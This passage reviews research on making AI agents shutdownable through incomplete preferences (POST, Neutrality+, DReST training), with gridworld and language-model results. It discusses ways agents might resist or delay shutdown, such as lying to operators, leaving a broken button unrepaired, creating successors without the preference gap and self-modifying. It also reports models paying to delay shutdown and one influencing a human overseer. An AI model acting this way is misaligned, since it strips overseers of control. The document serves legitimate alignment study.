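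Thornley answers the general worry by arguing that repeated choices can turn gaps into preferences but can't reverse preferences the agent already has. He expects resisting shutdown to be worse than not resisting at every trajectory length, because it uses up time, energy or computing power. In his button example, he argues that earlier choices could make the agent block the button only if it had at first considered some trajectories impossible and later gave them a positive probability. He doesn't expect competent agents to change their beliefs in that way, though he said this idea was new and he wasn't yet confident in it. The reply works for the single choice in his table, but it doesn't cover the plan made before the task is known, because that plan is better on average among the long trajectories and uses few resources.

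One reader also doubted that resistance always requires the agent to give something up. The agent might sometimes have nothing better to do, or lying to its operators might take fewer resources than collecting real data. The button might also break by itself, and the agent would then save resources by not repairing it.

An agent might also change its preferences directly. It normally has a reason to protect a preference, since a future self with different preferences would produce results it now considers worse. Thornley has admitted that the agent has no evident reason of this kind to protect a gap in its preferences. Timothy L. Williamson has argued that it does.

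Thornley's table suggests one possible reason for an agent to keep its preferences incomplete. If the agent came to prefer late shutdown, it would later block the button and get 0 or 2 instead of 1 or 3. By its present standards, that is worse however long it lives, so an agent that follows Neutrality+ should refuse the change. But this reason is weaker the less blocking the button reduces the agent's score. If blocking didn't reduce the score at all, both actions would score the same, and the agent would lose nothing by acquiring the preference. This reason also doesn't rule out the plan for easy and hard tasks, which Neutrality+ recommends.

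Designers could also train the agent for stability. Thornley points out that it's enough for this purpose if training can produce agents that make a plan and stick to it, even if doing so isn't always rational. He has also suggested training agents not to change their beliefs in the way that could undermine Timestep Dominance. Whether gaps survive is therefore partly a question about training, which experiments can investigate.

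The agent could also create other agents that lack its gap. In a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one reply acknowledged that POST doesn't rule this out, because the agent would create them if doing so looked good enough at each possible length. The reply added that exact copies would share the gap, and that changing a copy's preferences without damaging its abilities would probably require a new training process. The agent also wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing in order to delay shutdown, so people would be more likely to notice.

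### Training agents to choose at random

Ordinary training rewards an agent for whichever option scores best, so it tends to produce agents that always pick the same length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward that discourages this, called the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same small maze, or gridworld, many times without remembering its earlier runs. In the i-th run, collecting a coin of value c earns

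λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at the current length.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in both of its first two runs. Choosing the long one again multiplies its reward for a coin by 0.9, while switching to the short one multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember its last choice, so it has to randomise. Thornley and colleagues proved that the policies with the highest expected reward choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible at whichever length they choose. Their experiment used one gridworld and a simple learning method that stores a separate entry for each situation, so it couldn't show whether the behaviour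 would carry over to new situations.

Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others. The agents moved around grids of up to five by five cells, collecting coins, and could enter a particular cell to delay shutdown. The comparison agents simply received each coin's value as a reward. The experimenters scored every agent on two measures:

- Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, an 80–20 split scores 0.72, and always choosing the same length scores 0.
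- Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

After 100 million steps, the DReST agents scored about 0.75 on both usefulness and neutrality in the new gridworlds, whether they were trained with PPO or A2C. The comparison agents scored close to 0 on neutrality. The DReST agents' usefulness was also 11% higher than the comparison agents' with PPO and 18% higher with A2C, although the comparison agents had done better in the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising particular gridworlds.

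The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds two language models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered a good and a bad short trajectory and a good and a bad long one. The test used 500 prompts about other kinds of task, and the experimenters read off the probability that the model gave to each answer:

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
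|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a long trajectory | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The models learned almost exactly the behavior that was rewarded, but it is less certain that they acquired a gap in their preferences. The reward depends on the share of the available score, and the best short and best long trajectories both earn the full share. An agent with complete preferences over shares would therefore be indifferent between them, however much more the long one offered in total. Such an agent seems to have a gap when outcomes are measured in coins, but its preferences are already complete, so a contract has no gap to fill.

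Another test came closer to the shutdown problem. In 500 further prompts, the models could make a longer trajectory more likely by accepting a lower score at each length. This always raised the expected score, so a maximiser would do it, but an agent that followed Neutrality+ would not. The models had not been trained on choices between lotteries.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
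|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts where paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The two rows show that a model that always gave its most likely answer would almost never pay to delay shutdown, while one that sampled its answers, as language models often do, would still pay in more than a fifth of cases. Neutrality+ requires an agent never to pay in these cases. If Qwen faced ten such choices and paid with an independent probability of 29.7% each time, the probability that it would pay at least once is 97%.

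Even before training, Llama accepted a lower score to influence shutdown in less than half of cases, and training moved it further from an even split, so the change wasn't just added randomness. In control tests with 200 prompts each, Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved the score at each length, and was close to indifferent when it left the score unchanged. Llama became reluctant in both cases, so it seems to have learned partly to avoid influencing shutdown regardless of the score. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, the prompts said explicitly that it could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

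### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that neutrality makes agents perform worse. In one of the gridworlds, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or delay shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. A perfectly neutral agent delays half the time and collects 3 on average, whereas an ordinary agent always delays and collects 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average only 51. Both agents would still have perfect usefulness, because usefulness is measured only by comparison with agents that shut down at the same time.

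Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference but kept their definition because an agent that collected the most coins overall would have to prefer the longer trajectory, and so might resist shutdown. Thornley argues that agents that follow Neutrality+ can still be useful in the ordinary sense, as the example of the investment suggests. They would work as hard as an ordinary maximiser that couldn't affect its own shutdown. But they wouldn't use any resources merely to keep running, even when their users would want them to. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure in later experiments how much usefulness is lost this way.

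Whether incomplete preferences are worth their drawbacks depends on how likely a capable agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown. Thorstad points out that Thornley's theorem about agents with complete preferences leaves out the request to shut down. An agent that cared about human wishes might take the request as evidence that continuing would be harmful, and stop even without a gap in its preferences. Thornley intends POST for agents that don't reliably care about human wishes, so he and Thorstad disagree mostly about how often training will produce such agents.

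### Self-modification

None of the agents in these experiments could change its own preferences. The gridworld agents could only move, and the language models could only pick one of the answers in a prompt. Neither kind of agent could sign a contract, build a successor or commit to a plan for later choices. The training also relied on the agents not remembering earlier runs, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's argument is about what an agent would arrange for a whole series of choices.

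A more direct test would be to tell a trained model that its task may be easy or hard and, before it finds out which, let it pay to commit to a rule for influencing the button. With the numbers in the example above, an agent that followed Neutrality+ perfectly would pay. Training that brought the models closer to Neutrality+ would improve their scores on the existing tests but could make them more likely to fail this one.
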